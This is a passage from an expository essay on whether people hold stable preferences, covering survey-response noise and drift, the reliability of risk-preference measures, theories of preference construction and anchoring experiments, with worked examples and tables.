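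Converse and Achen therefore agree that most of the switching was noise and little of it was drift, but they disagree about whether people had an underlying opinion. The two imaginary populations do differ at a fourth interview, when about 388 of Converse's people would have taken the same side every time, compared with about 361 of Achen's. Such a small difference would be hard to detect in a real survey, where opinions also change.

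Converse also went through the open-ended parts of the interviews and picked out people who had brought up a controversy without prompting. Their answers on that controversy were much steadier, almost as steady as party loyalty. He argued that a question can be perfectly reliable for people who care about the subject and useless for people who don't, so its reliability depends on who is answering as well as on the question. Achen noted that Converse himself had reported rewording the questions for members of Congress because the originals were too simplistic for them to answer comfortably.

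If vague questions are the problem, asking more of them should help. Averaging four answers with independent noise cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter of that in a single answer, while preserving any opinion the answers share. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many survey questions on broad subjects such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than the single answers, and they concluded that voters' apparent incoherence came from measurement error. In *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, Freeze and Montgomery (2015) also argue that other researchers have overstated the public's instability.

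### Knowing which side you are on

In *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney object that averaging reduces noise from every source. It smooths out the effects of a badly worded question, but also the answers of a person who has mixed feelings about taxes and makes up her mind afresh each time she is asked. A steadier average therefore doesn't show that the question was at fault.

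They looked instead at who gave the unsteady answers. Earlier researchers had tried this by comparing people who knew a lot about politics in general with people who knew little, and had often found only modest differences. Freeder and colleagues used a more specific test. They counted a person as knowing "what goes with what" on an issue if, in both interviews, she correctly placed the Democratic candidate or party to the left of the Republican one. (For Britain, they used Labour and the Conservatives.)

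In an American survey from 1972 to 1976, the correlation between people's average answers to four economic questions in the two years was 0.88 for those who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 for those who placed them correctly on none. Across six comparisons from American and British surveys, the correlations for these two groups averaged 0.82 and 0.34. Using four questions instead of one raised the correlation by only 0.18 on average, and by very little for people who couldn't place the parties. If question wording had been the main reason answers changed, the correlation should have risen for these people too.

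People who know the parties' positions tend to hold more extreme views, and a group whose views are widely spread will show a higher correlation between its first and second answers even if those answers are just as noisy. Freeder and colleagues therefore also measured how far people moved along the scale and how often they stayed on the same side, and people who knew the parties' positions were still more stable. The same person was also more stable on issues where she knew the parties' positions than on issues where she didn't, so the carelessness of some survey takers can't explain the result.

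People who knew where the parties stood but disagreed with their own gave steady answers on a few issues, such as abortion and marijuana, but their answers on most others fluctuated a great deal. They understood the questions as well as anyone, so understanding was evidently not enough to make an answer stable. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, based on both knowledge of the parties' positions and agreement with one's own party.

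Achen's strongest claim is hard to maintain after this, because a vague question should be vague for nearly everybody, and the instability is concentrated in particular people. But the evidence doesn't fully support Converse's picture of people answering as if by coin flip either. When Freeder and colleagues averaged the 25 economic questions that Ansolabehere and colleagues had used, even the least knowledgeable fifth of respondents had a correlation of 0.52 over four years. Random answers would give a correlation near zero however many were averaged. Most of these people seem to have had some general leaning on economic matters but no settled view on the particular policies.

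Some respondents who give steady answers care about an issue and chose their party because of it. Others may just remember their party's position and repeat it, and Freeder and colleagues don't claim to know how many are in each group. A man who recalls that his party opposes foreign aid can give the same answer for twenty years without ever having considered foreign aid. His answers would have a reliability close to 1 even though he constructed each one on the spot.

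### A taste for risk over twenty years

Few people spend much time thinking about who should supply electricity, so political opinions may be unusually weak. Risk is more familiar, because people regularly decide whether to drive fast, have another drink or put their savings into shares. Economists have often treated a person's appetite for risk as a lasting part of her character.

Researchers measure risk preference in three main ways. Attitude measures ask people how willing they are to take risks. Frequency measures ask how often they do risky things, such as smoking or gambling. Behavioural measures have them choose between gambles or play a game in which they can win or lose money. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They pooled 33 long-running surveys, which contained 358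 measures and 579,114 respondents, and calculated how strongly people's earlier answers correlated with their later ones over gaps of up to 20 years.

To interpret these correlations, they used the Meta-analytic Stability and Change model, or MASC, which Anusic and Schimmack had developed for research on personality. It exploits the different timing of noise and drift. Noise lowers the correlation immediately, since two answers a day apart already disagree. Drift lowers it gradually. If researchers plot the correlation against the time between answers, the height of the curve at the start reflects noise and its later fall reflects drift. The formula is

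r = rel × (change × (stabch^t − 1) + 1)

where r is the correlation between answers given t years apart. Rel is the reliability. Change is the share of the reliable differences between people that comes from things that can change, such as income or circumstances, while the rest is permanent. Stabch is the fraction of the changeable part that carries over from one year to the next, so a low value means fast change.

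Suppose that reliability is 0.6, that half of the reliable differences can change, and that 80% of the changeable part carries over each year. After five years, the changeable half has kept 0.8⁵, or about a third, of its original pattern, so the correlation is 0.6 × (0.5 × (0.33 − 1) + 1), or about 0.40. The table also shows the result for a reliability of 0.25, with the other two numbers unchanged.

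| Time between answers | Reliability 0.60 | Reliability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 5 years | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 10 years | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Very long | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Both measures eventually lose half of their correlation because the preferences behind them change in the same way. But a researcher who saw only the ten-year correlations of 0.33 and 0.14 might think the second preference had changed much more. Converse's result is the special case in which preferences don't change, so the correlation stays constant over time.

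Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for attitude measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural measures. Frequency measures varied widely, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour. Behavioural measures all had low reliability, from 0.33 for investment tasks to 0.21 for insurance tasks.

The low figure for behaviour is surprising, because measures with more questions are generally more reliable. Most of the behavioural measures combined several choices about money, while most of the attitude measures asked people a single question about themselves. Even so, people's answers to the attitude questions were more consistent when they were asked again.

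The three kinds of measure drifted in broadly similar ways, with some change and a good deal of long-term continuity. Attitudes were steadiest in middle age. Behavioural measures differed from the other two mainly in how noisy they were.

### Do the measures agree?

A noisy measure may still be useful if its average is right, and one can check it against other measures of the same thing. Bagaïni and colleagues correlated different measures of risk preference taken from the same people at the same time. The average correlation was 0.17. Attitude measures agreed best with each other, at 0.41, but measures of different kinds correlated at about 0.1 or less.

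Some disagreement is inevitable when measures are noisy. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, of three measures of uncertainty preference, give the standard correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If attitude and behavioural measures captured exactly the same thing, their noise alone would limit the correlation between them to

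√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39

A correlation of 0.1 is about a quarter of that. So noise makes the disagreement look worse than it is, but removing the noise would raise the correlation to only about 0.26.

Bagaïni and colleagues tested the role of noise in another way, by asking whether pairs of more reliable measures agreed better. They hardly did. Reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. It mattered much more whether both measures were of the same kind and concerned the same part of life, such as health or gambling. (Reliability, kind, subject and everything else they considered explained only 27.6% of the variation, so much of it remains a mystery.)

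The behavioural measures correlated with each other at 0.20, and with reliabilities of 0.25 the correlation could hardly have been higher than 0.25. This rough calculation suggests that many of the measures have something in common, but it may be little more than a way of handling money tasks, since nearly all of them concern financial risks.

### A trait that the tasks don't reach

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) presents the best case for a stable taste for risk. The researchers had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day completing 39 measures, which included all three kinds. They then looked for a general factor, a single score that would explain why people who score high on one measure tend to score high on others. Psychologists use the same method to study general intelligence.

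Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference that was very stable over time. When 109 of the participants came back six months later, their scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores. The average correlation was 0.68 for attitude measures and 0.46 for behavioural measures. The general factor linked people's descriptions of themselves to their reports of drinking, smoking and other risky activities, but it explained little or nothing about how they behaved in the tasks. When Frey and colleagues applied a stricter standard for including measures in their model, every behavioural measure dropped out.

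The tasks barely agreed even with each other. In one, participants pump up a balloon on a screen, earning money with each pump and losing it all if the balloon bursts. In others, they choose between lotteries or turn over cards. The average correlation between behavioural measures was 0.08. When Frey and colleagues ranked participants from most to least daring on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was almost the same as random ranks would have produced. Correcting for unreliability raised the correlations but didn't eliminate the difference between the tasks and the questionnaires.

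In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017), Pedroni and colleagues examined six behavioural methods in these same 1,507 people. They found little consistency across the methods, partly because people used different strategies in different tasks, and suggested that people may construct their risk preferences during elicitation. The two papers share several authors and their conclusions are compatible, although people sometimes cite them on opposite sides of the debate about whether risk preference exists. The stable factor comes from what people report about themselves, while the evidence of construction comes from what they do in tasks.

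Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2020), in *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, also think the tasks probably disagree because they engage different mental processes. They scanned the brains of 116 of the participants during the balloon game and a series of gambles. The odds and prizes of the gambles were on the screen, but in the balloon game participants had to learn from experience when a balloon was likely to burst. Someone might therefore stop early because she is cautious, because she has just lost three balloons in a row or because she has misjudged how long they last. How brain activity related to risk-taking depended on which measure of risk-taking the researchers used.

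If the lottery tasks were all poor measures of a single trait, combining them should cancel out their separate errors and give a much more stable score. Frey and colleagues combined the tasks into a common score, but over six months it was not substantially more stable than the individual tasks. This counts against that explanation and fits better with people working out an answer to each task as they meet it, while carrying over some habits between similar tasks.

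The questionnaires look much more like imperfect measures of something lasting. Combining them did produce a steadier score, and their results agree across different parts of life. They might still measure only a stable self-image, since a woman who thinks of herself as a daredevil will describe herself as one whenever she is asked. Frey and colleagues answer this objection with research on impulsivity, where people's descriptions of themselves correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who know them, while behavioural tasks correlate with those descriptions at only about 0.1. Friends may believe a person's self-image too, but they have also seen how the person behaves.

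Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer the questionnaires by recalling typical episodes from their lives, and that their answers are steady because they recall similar episodes each time. If so, the answers reflect a lasting fact about how a person has tended to live, but she doesn't need to have a stored number for how much risk she likes.

### Changing an answer on purpose

Some people may want to give different answers when asked the same question again. The explanations so far have all treated differing answers as a fault in the question or the person.

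In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between lotteries and repeated some of the choices. In one part of the experiment, the repetitions were far apart, as in most earlier experiments, so participants might have forgotten their previous choice or been in a different mood. In another part, the experimenters told participants that they would face the same choice three times in a row, and a large majority still switched at least once. Forgetting and changes of mood can hardly explain switches within a minute. Participants switched mainly when neither lottery was clearly better, and some were even willing to pay a small fee to have a coin flip decide.

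A participant in an experiment like this usually receives the outcome of one choice picked at random. If she picks the safe lottery twice and the risky one once, she has in effect given herself a two-thirds chance of playing the safe one. She may like that mixture better than either lottery, perhaps because she can't decide and wants to hedge. In that case her preference for the mixture is stable, but an analyst who fitted a fixed ranking of the two lotteries to her choices would record the variation as noise.

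Hedging probably doesn't explain all inconsistent choices. It makes no sense when one option is clearly better, and people sometimes make careless mistakes. Not everyone is inconsistent, either. Many people in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment chose the safer bet every time.

Converse had considered something similar in 1964. The people he called random might have understood the question about electric power very well but been perfectly torn, with a 50% chance of choosing either side. He thought this absurd, because the question would have had to leave so many people exactly balanced and hardly anyone leaning slightly one way. He also saw that a small change making one option more attractive would test the idea, since it should tip a person who is torn towards that option, while a person with no opinion should go on answering at random. The same test would work for lotteries. If an experimenter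 added a pound to one of the prizes and repeated the choice, a participant who had been hedging should pick the improved lottery more often.

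## How are preferences constructed, and is there anything beneath?

Researchers have proposed several ways people might work out many of their answers on the spot. The proposals differ in what persists from one occasion to the next. Only what persists could drift, so people who study preference change have a reason to care which proposal is right.

### Choosing how to choose

The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson started from the limits of attention. A woman comparing flats rarely has a ready-made ranking of them, and she can't keep every detail in mind at once. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue in *Constructive consumer choice processes* that people like her construct a preference using one of several strategies, and that which one they use depends on the task.

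Suppose she gives each of three flats a score out of 10 on each feature. Low rent matters most to her, so she gives it 50% of the weight, the commute 30% and space 20%.

| | Low rent | Commute | Space | Weighted score | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6.2 | 16 |
| Flat B | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.1 | 21 |
| Flat C | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7.0 | 23 |

Suppose a renter has scored flats A, B and C on rent, commute and floor plan. If she multiplies each score by the feature's weight and adds up the results, she chooses flat B. If she skips the weights, which is easier, she chooses C. If she looks only at the feature she cares about most, she chooses A. Her opinion of each rent, commute and floor plan is the same in all three cases. She might do the full sum when she has an evening to spare, and look only at the rent when an agent is waiting for an answer. People also change strategy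 halfway through because of something they notice about the options.

On this account, her answers should be steady while the task stays the same, and change when she has more options or less time. The account also allows for something stable underneath. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues asked people both to choose between apartments and to rate them. The feature that people judged more important affected their choices more than their ratings, so the two methods could rank the same apartments differently. Mellers and her co-authors could explain this with models in which strategies or weights varied between the tasks but the value of each feature stayed constant. Constant values are therefore compatible with such reversals, although a model in which the values changed too might fit as well.

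### What comes to mind first

Strategies need information, and much of it comes from memory. Weber and Johnson argue in *Constructing Preferences from Memory* that preferences should therefore behave like memories. The part of their argument about the order in which people search their memories is called query theory.

Suppose somebody offers to buy a woman's mug. According to query theory, she asks herself, one question at a time and usually without noticing, what is good about the mug and what is bad about it. She recalls more in answer to the first question than the second, because recalling some things makes competing things harder to recall for a while. Weber and Johnson compare this to struggling to remember a new phone number when somebody reads out your old one. The price she names reflects the balance of what came to mind.

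A seller naturally considers the mug's good points first, and a buyer its drawbacks. This could explain the endowment effect, in which owners ask more for an object than other people will pay for it. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan, who first developed query theory, tested this explanation by having people consider the good points and drawbacks in the reverse order. When sellers began with the drawbacks, the gap between the prices shrank or disappeared.

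An earlier experiment by Stephen Hoch shows how brief the interference can be. Hoch asked people to list reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they wouldn't, and varied which list came first. People wrote more reasons in the first list, and those who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy. When Hoch left a gap between the lists and the prediction, the second list had more influence instead.

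Under query theory, the same question should prompt the same order of queries each time, and so bias answers in the same way rather than make them vary at random. Answers should change when the question prompts a different order, as the framing experiments found, or when something has made one set of memories easier to reach. Weber and Johnson give the example of a supermarket where French wine sold better on days when French music was playing, and German wine on days when German music was playing. Most shoppers denied that the music had affected them. Experiments on such unnoticed influences have a mixed record of replication, and their evidence is less secure than the evidence on the order of queries. One that Weber and Johnson also cite, in which people walked more slowly after reading words about old age, later failed to replicate.

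### Compared with what?

A person who lists a £12 prize among a gamble's good points has to judge that £12 is a lot. In 2006, Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed a theory called decision by sampling, in which people have no internal scale for turning pounds into value and can only tell which of two amounts is larger.

To judge how good £12 is, a person first gathers a few other amounts, some from memory and some from whatever is in front of her. She then compares the £12 with each of them, and its value to her is the share of those amounts that it exceeds. If she gathers £2, £5, £10, £20 and £50, the £12 is larger than three of the five and gets a value of 0.6. If she has spent the afternoon looking at larger prizes, she might gather £5, £15, £20, £30 and £40 instead. The same £12 is then larger than only one of the five and gets 0.2.

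The theory also explains why an extra £10 seems to matter more to someone who has £10 than to someone who has £500. Most of the sums people come across are small, so an increase from £10 to £20 passes many remembered amounts, while an increase from £500 to £510 passes hardly any.

Chater, Johansson and Hall (2011), in *The non-existence of risk attitude*, describe an experiment on gambles that fits this account. People chose a gamble a little below the middle of the range they saw, both when the range was low-risk and low-return and when it was high-risk and high-return, though the two ranges didn't overlap. Someone with a fixed ideal balance of risk and return should have chosen a gamble at the end of at least one range. But participants may have taken the range as a hint about what a sensible gamble looks like, in which case the result is weaker evidence about how they judge value.

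If decision by sampling is right, repeated answers should vary a little because people recall different amounts each time. They should also shift more permanently when the amounts people see in daily life change. A woman who moves from a cheap town to an expensive one would gradually become less impressed by £12, though the only change in her taste for money would be the amounts she compares it with.

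### A store of considerations

The best-known sampling account of political opinions is John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They define a consideration as a reason for favouring one side of an issue over the other. The thought that the Pentagon wastes money, for example, is a consideration against more defence spending. They assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance, although recent thoughts are more likely to. People then answer by averaging the considerations that came to mind.

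Suppose that 60% of a woman's many considerations favour higher government spending. When an interviewer asks about it, three of them come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. She favours higher spending if all three point that way, or if exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 ≈ 0.65

So she says yes 65% of the time. If the interviewer comes back after she has forgotten the first conversation, the chance that her two answers disagree is

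2 × 0.648 × 0.352 ≈ 0.46

She contradicts herself nearly half the time, although her considerations haven't changed at all. The result depends heavily on how one-sided her considerations are:

| Share of considerations in favour | Chance of saying yes | Chance that two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 46% |
| 75% | 84% | 26% |
| 90% | 97% | 5% |

Thinking harder helps much less. If nine considerations came to mind instead of three, the woman with 60% of her considerations in favour would still contradict herself 39% of the time. This fits Zaller's explanation that people who follow politics closely give steadier answers because they mostly accept arguments from their own side, which makes their considerations more one-sided.

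The model also complicates the search for drift, because a real shift in a woman's considerations can make her less likely to change her answer. Suppose the share of favourable considerations rises from 60% to 75% between two interviews. The chance that her answers disagree is then 0.352 × 0.844 + 0.648 × 0.156, or about 40%, which is lower than if the share had stayed at 60%.

These sums treat the two draws as independent, but recent thoughts are more likely to be drawn, so answers given close together should be more alike. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, imagines a man who wants government services but hates paying for them. Around 15 April, when Americans' income tax is due, he thinks of his taxes and wants services cut. A few months later, after a news report about teachers losing their jobs, he wants the opposite. If he were interviewed twice in the same week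 of April, he would probably give the same opinion both times, and a researcher might mistake it for a settled one. A mood like this affects later answers for a while and then fades, so whether it counts as noise or drift depends on how far apart the interviews are.

### Are the considerations real?

To see what people were thinking, Zaller and Feldman used a survey from May and June 1987 that asked about government job guarantees, aid to Black Americans, and government services. Interviewers asked half of the participants, just after they answered, what had gone through their minds. They asked the other half to talk through the ideas in the question before answering.

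One participant, a teacher, emphatically favoured more spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. People can apparently give strong and contradictory answers without feeling torn on either occasion. On each issue, about 75% of those who talked about it before answering expressed some conflict. Among those who explained themselves afterwards, 36% to 48% did, but they were only giving reasons for an answer they had already settled on.

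The reasons people gave also correlated with the side they took. The correlation averaged about 0.70 when they gave their reasons after answering and 0.40 when they gave them before. If people had simply recalled opinions they formed long ago, their thoughts during the interview might have had little to do with their answers.

The higher correlation is less trustworthy because people readily make up reasons for what they have already done. Chater and his co-authors describe experiments on what Johansson and Hall call choice blindness. A participant picks the more attractive of two faces, then the experimenter uses a conjuring trick to hand her the other one and asks why she chose it. She typically doesn't notice the swap, and explains the choice she never made with about as much detail and feeling as people explaining a real one. Those who explained their opinions afterwards may also have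 made up their reasons. The lower correlation avoids this problem because its participants gave their reasons before they had an answer to justify, but Zaller and Feldman don't treat it as proof that the reasons caused the answers.

Better evidence comes from changing what people have just been thinking about. In a Cold War survey, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should let American reporters in, 73% were. The first question presumably made people think about fairness. If people had fixed opinions and were only unsure how to express them, an earlier question shouldn't have moved so many of them in the same direction.

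The sampling account is harder to separate from Achen's theory of vague questions when the only evidence is a series of answers to a single question. An analyst could call the woman's 65% chance of saying yes her true attitude and treat each answer as that attitude plus error. Zaller accepts that correcting for error makes people's opinions look much more stable, but, like Freeder and colleagues, he objects to corrections that remove mixed feelings along with the error. He also writes that he doesn't think his model fully explained the problem.

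Zaller now also thinks that surveys miss some real opinions. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would turn against him if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls didn't show such a deep commitment, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right. Such an opinion would be stable and politically important, but might not appear in survey answers until events brought it out.

### No risk attitude at all

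In all of these accounts, people construct a preference and then express it. Chater and colleagues want to drop even the constructed preference, arguing that psychologists can explain risky choices without supposing that anyone has an attitude to risk, including one they have just made up.

They suggest that people copy others and their own past choices. A man invests in a hedge fund because his friends do, and skis because he has skied for years. He also tries to explain his past choices and act in keeping with his explanation. This makes him somewhat consistent, but only where he can see that a new choice resembles an old one. He will probably treat one unpasteurized cheese like another, and one insurance policy like another. He won't notice that buying insurance and buying a lottery ticket both involve accepting or avoiding risk, so there is no reason for those choices to agree.

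This predicts steady answers to a familiar question and almost no connection between answers to questions that look different. It fits the weak agreement between slider values and choices in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, and the weak agreement among behavioural tasks in Frey and colleagues' study.

The stable general factor in the same study counts against the copying account, because it spans risky activities that don't much resemble each other, such as smoking and driving fast. Chater and his co-authors could reply that people copy their friends, and that friends who smoke may also drive fast. But they would still have to explain why some people end up with such friends and others don't, and a taste for risk is an obvious candidate. The paper's boldest evidence, that misleading people about their earlier gambles changed their later ones, was also unpublished when they cited it. Their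 case is strong for laboratory gambles but weaker for everyday choices.

### The pillow

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson thought his colleagues had gone too far in the opposite direction from economists. In a 2008 article, he described immediately liking a pillow in a shop and argued that people have inherent preferences. He defined these as stable, long-held components or dispositions that exist even before anything has tested them. A person could have been disposed to like motion-controlled video games years before any existed.

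Simonson argued that experimenters had exaggerated construction by designing studies to produce it. They put carefully chosen options side by side, gave people unfamiliar numbers to compare, and rarely checked whether the effects lasted. He expected inherent preferences to show more clearly when people try a product themselves and have fewer reference points to sway them. If he is right, people's repeated answers should vary less after they have used a product, and should settle near the same point whatever advertisement or display they first saw.

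Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008), in *Preference construction and preference stability*, replied that stable preferences had never been a problem for theories of construction. They also pointed out that construction can affect both how much people expect to enjoy something and how much they do enjoy it. That weakens Simonson's proposal, because the shop's lighting or the price tag might have made the pillow itself feel better. Above all, they found the notion of an inherent preference unclear, and thought it more useful to study the conditions in which preferences are stable.

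Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agreed with Simonson on the main point but admitted that his claim about inherent preferences is hard to test. If a shopper likes a pillow at once, a dormant preference may have become active, or something in the shop may have affected him without his noticing. If his liking fades, a defender of the claim can say that the inherent preference was for something else. *The Synthesis of Preference* suggests looking for broader dispositions. For example, a child who has never eaten chocolate may be disposed to like sweet things, and so will prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. The child had no earlier preference between the two, but the new preference comes from an existing disposition.

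They also point out that even one of the standard demonstrations of construction depends on preferences people already had. An experimenter adds a decoy to a choice between two products. The decoy is worse than the first product in every way but not worse than the second in every way, and its presence makes people more likely to choose the first. This only works on people who can tell that the decoy is worse, which means they must already prefer more speed to less, or a lower price to a higher one.

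Amos Tversky and Simonson had earlier written down a way of combining the two ideas, which Kivetz and colleagues discuss:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here V is how much a person values option x when she sees it among the set of options S. The first term, v, is the value she would give x whatever the other options were. The second, g, is what the other options add or take away, and θ sets how much weight that effect has. Suppose a laptop is worth 60 to her in a particular shop. It might be worth 50 in itself and gain 10 from the laptops beside it, or be worth 40 and gain 20. Her choices in that shop would fit both accounts, however many times she visited. To tell them apart, a researcher has to see her choose from different sets and assume that v stays the same when the set changes, which a thoroughgoing constructionist would deny.

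### Preferences that need practice

The discovered preference hypothesis is another way to defend the idea that people have stable preferences. Charles Plott, who proposed it in 1996, held that people need practice, feedback and a good enough incentive before their decisions reveal what they prefer.

A person's first few answers may therefore be erratic. With experience they should settle in the same place, whichever answer she started with and whichever method the researcher uses. Until then, her answers can change permanently without any change in her preference. Suppose a woman rates olives 30 out of 100 the first time she tries them, 70 the tenth time, and about 70 from then on. Plott could say she has found out that she likes olives, while someone else could say she has come to like them. Only the second explanation involves preference drift, but both fit her ratings.

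The best support for the hypothesis comes from markets that eliminated preference reversals, though traders there may only have learned to avoid penalties. Robert Sugden and his co-authors ran an experiment on preference reversal in repeated markets and doubted that such markets generally reveal preferences free of anomalies, even among the marginal traders, whose bids set the price. This is a serious difficulty, because economists could otherwise hope that a market would give sensible prices even if most of the people in it were confused. Traders also see what others have paid and may move their own bids towards that. Their bids would then settle at a level that depended on the other traders.

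In *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) considered whether the discovered preference hypothesis could explain away the evidence against expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. One well-known violation is that people give extra weight to a prize that is, or seems, certain, as in Kahneman and Tversky's $30 and $45 gambles. Participants may choose this way because they face dozens of tasks and don't think much about any of them, so Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden favoured experiments in which each person faces a single distinct task for real money. The same violations appeared in those experiments. A defender could answer that one task doesn't give people much practice. But the more practice people need before the hypothesis applies, the fewer real decisions it covers,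 and it is least informative about the unfamiliar choices where answers vary most.

### Three things that could drift

The film rater's scores of 62, 48 and 71 could have come from a ranking, a store of considerations or a habitual way of constructing answers. Each source could change over time, and the changes would show up in different places.

If she has a ranking and the film falls in it, the fall should show up however she is asked. She should rate the film lower, pay less to see it again and choose other films over it. Simonson and Plott would both expect this, once she has enough experience of films for her answers to reflect what she likes.

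If she has only a store of considerations, reading hostile reviews of the plot could lower her average rating, as the essay about the director did. Her ratings would still vary, and on a good day she might rate the film higher than she ever had. If a question made her think about the acting, she might give the same answer as last year.

A change in habit could affect her ratings of films she hasn't thought about for years. She might start judging films by whether she would watch them again instead of by how much they impressed her. Her memories of each film would be the same, but her ratings of long, gloomy masterpieces would all drop together. Her Friday evening choices might not change, since she may have been choosing that way all along. The same would happen with the woman comparing flats if she stopped adding up scores and looked only at the rent.

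Researchers disagree about whether constructing one answer changes what a person will use to construct the next. Simon and colleagues (2008) concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, and that these don't constrain their later decisions. In that case, answering would leave the store and the habits unchanged. But in the two experiments reported in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, decoys affected how much weight people learned to give each feature, and the effect persisted when they chose again. If that happens often, the film rater's second rating may measure something that the first rating helped to create.

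## Does asking or choosing change later answers?

Asking people about a preference might change it. A woman who has just named a price for a bottle of wine can remember that price when asked again, and if she starts from it, the first question has helped to cause the second answer. Psychologists and economists have reported such effects on prices, ratings and choices. Some of these effects are probably real, but in one famous experiment a good part of what looked like changing preferences was noise.

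### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students what they would pay for six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of Belgian chocolates. For each product, students first turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay. They might have to buy one of the products based on either answer, so they had a reason to answer carefully.

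The digits had a large effect on the prices, though they had nothing to do with the products. The fifth of the students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a similar share valued the rare wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the differences between the prices are sensible while their general level is arbitrary.

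Their explanation is that people often have only a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay something between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If her digits are 25, she could reasonably say yes or no to either wine at $25. If she says yes to the ordinary one, she will then price the rare one above $25 to be consistent. Someone who saw only her later answers would think she knew what wine was worth to her.

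Students may have been unsure what keyboards cost in shops, so the next experiments used something with no market price. Participants listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. In nine trials with real money, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was about 40 cents in the group first asked about 10 cents and about 60 cents in the group first asked about 50. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. The gap between them did not close over the nine trials, although by then they all knew how unpleasant the noise was.

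In a longer version of the experiment, some participants priced 100 seconds of noise, then 300, then 600, and others priced the same durations in the opposite order. The results show how much the later prices depended on the first.

| Length of noise | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The opening prices, $3.78 and $5.16, are fairly close, although one is for six times as much noise as the other. People apparently had little idea what price to start with, and then moved up or down from their first price.

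Ariely and colleagues tested whether participants were only taking the experimenters' numbers as hints about a fair price. They played people three different noises and attached a hypothetical price to each, either in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents or in the reverse order. By the third noise everyone had been given the same three prices, so if they were only using them as hints, both groups should have asked for about the same amount. But those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and those who started at 90 asked for 63, so the first price still had more influence than the latest one.

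Trading didn't remove the influence of the starting number either. When people in small groups bid against each other for the chance to be paid for listening, the bids within each group moved closer together, but around a level that depended on the group's starting number. The average payment was 59 cents in groups that started with a dollar and 8 cents in groups that started with a dime.

However, the effect was limited to prices. Participants with high social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average to hear the noise, and those with low ones demanded $3.55. But when they then ranked the noise against ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, the two groups rated it about equally annoying. The lasting difference was in how much money they wanted for the same annoyance. A researcher who tracked only the prices would find a steady difference between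 the groups and might wrongly conclude that one of them minded the noise more.

### How strong is the effect?

Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary starting number, is well established for guesses about facts. Psychologists repeated the classic experiments in 36 samples and found larger effects than the originals had. The evidence is mixed for the prices people put on products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used the same kind of manipulation and found very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries.

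Maniadis, Tufano and List (2013), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, also questioned how robust the results are, and used them to argue that replication raises confidence in a surprising finding. Suppose that one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, that experiments detect a true effect 80% of the time, and that 5% of false hypotheses pass the usual statistical test by chance. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true ones and 45 false ones will pass, so only 64% of the positive results are right. If an independent team repeats those 125 experiments, 64 true hypotheses and about two false ones will pass again, so about 97% of the results that pass twice are right.

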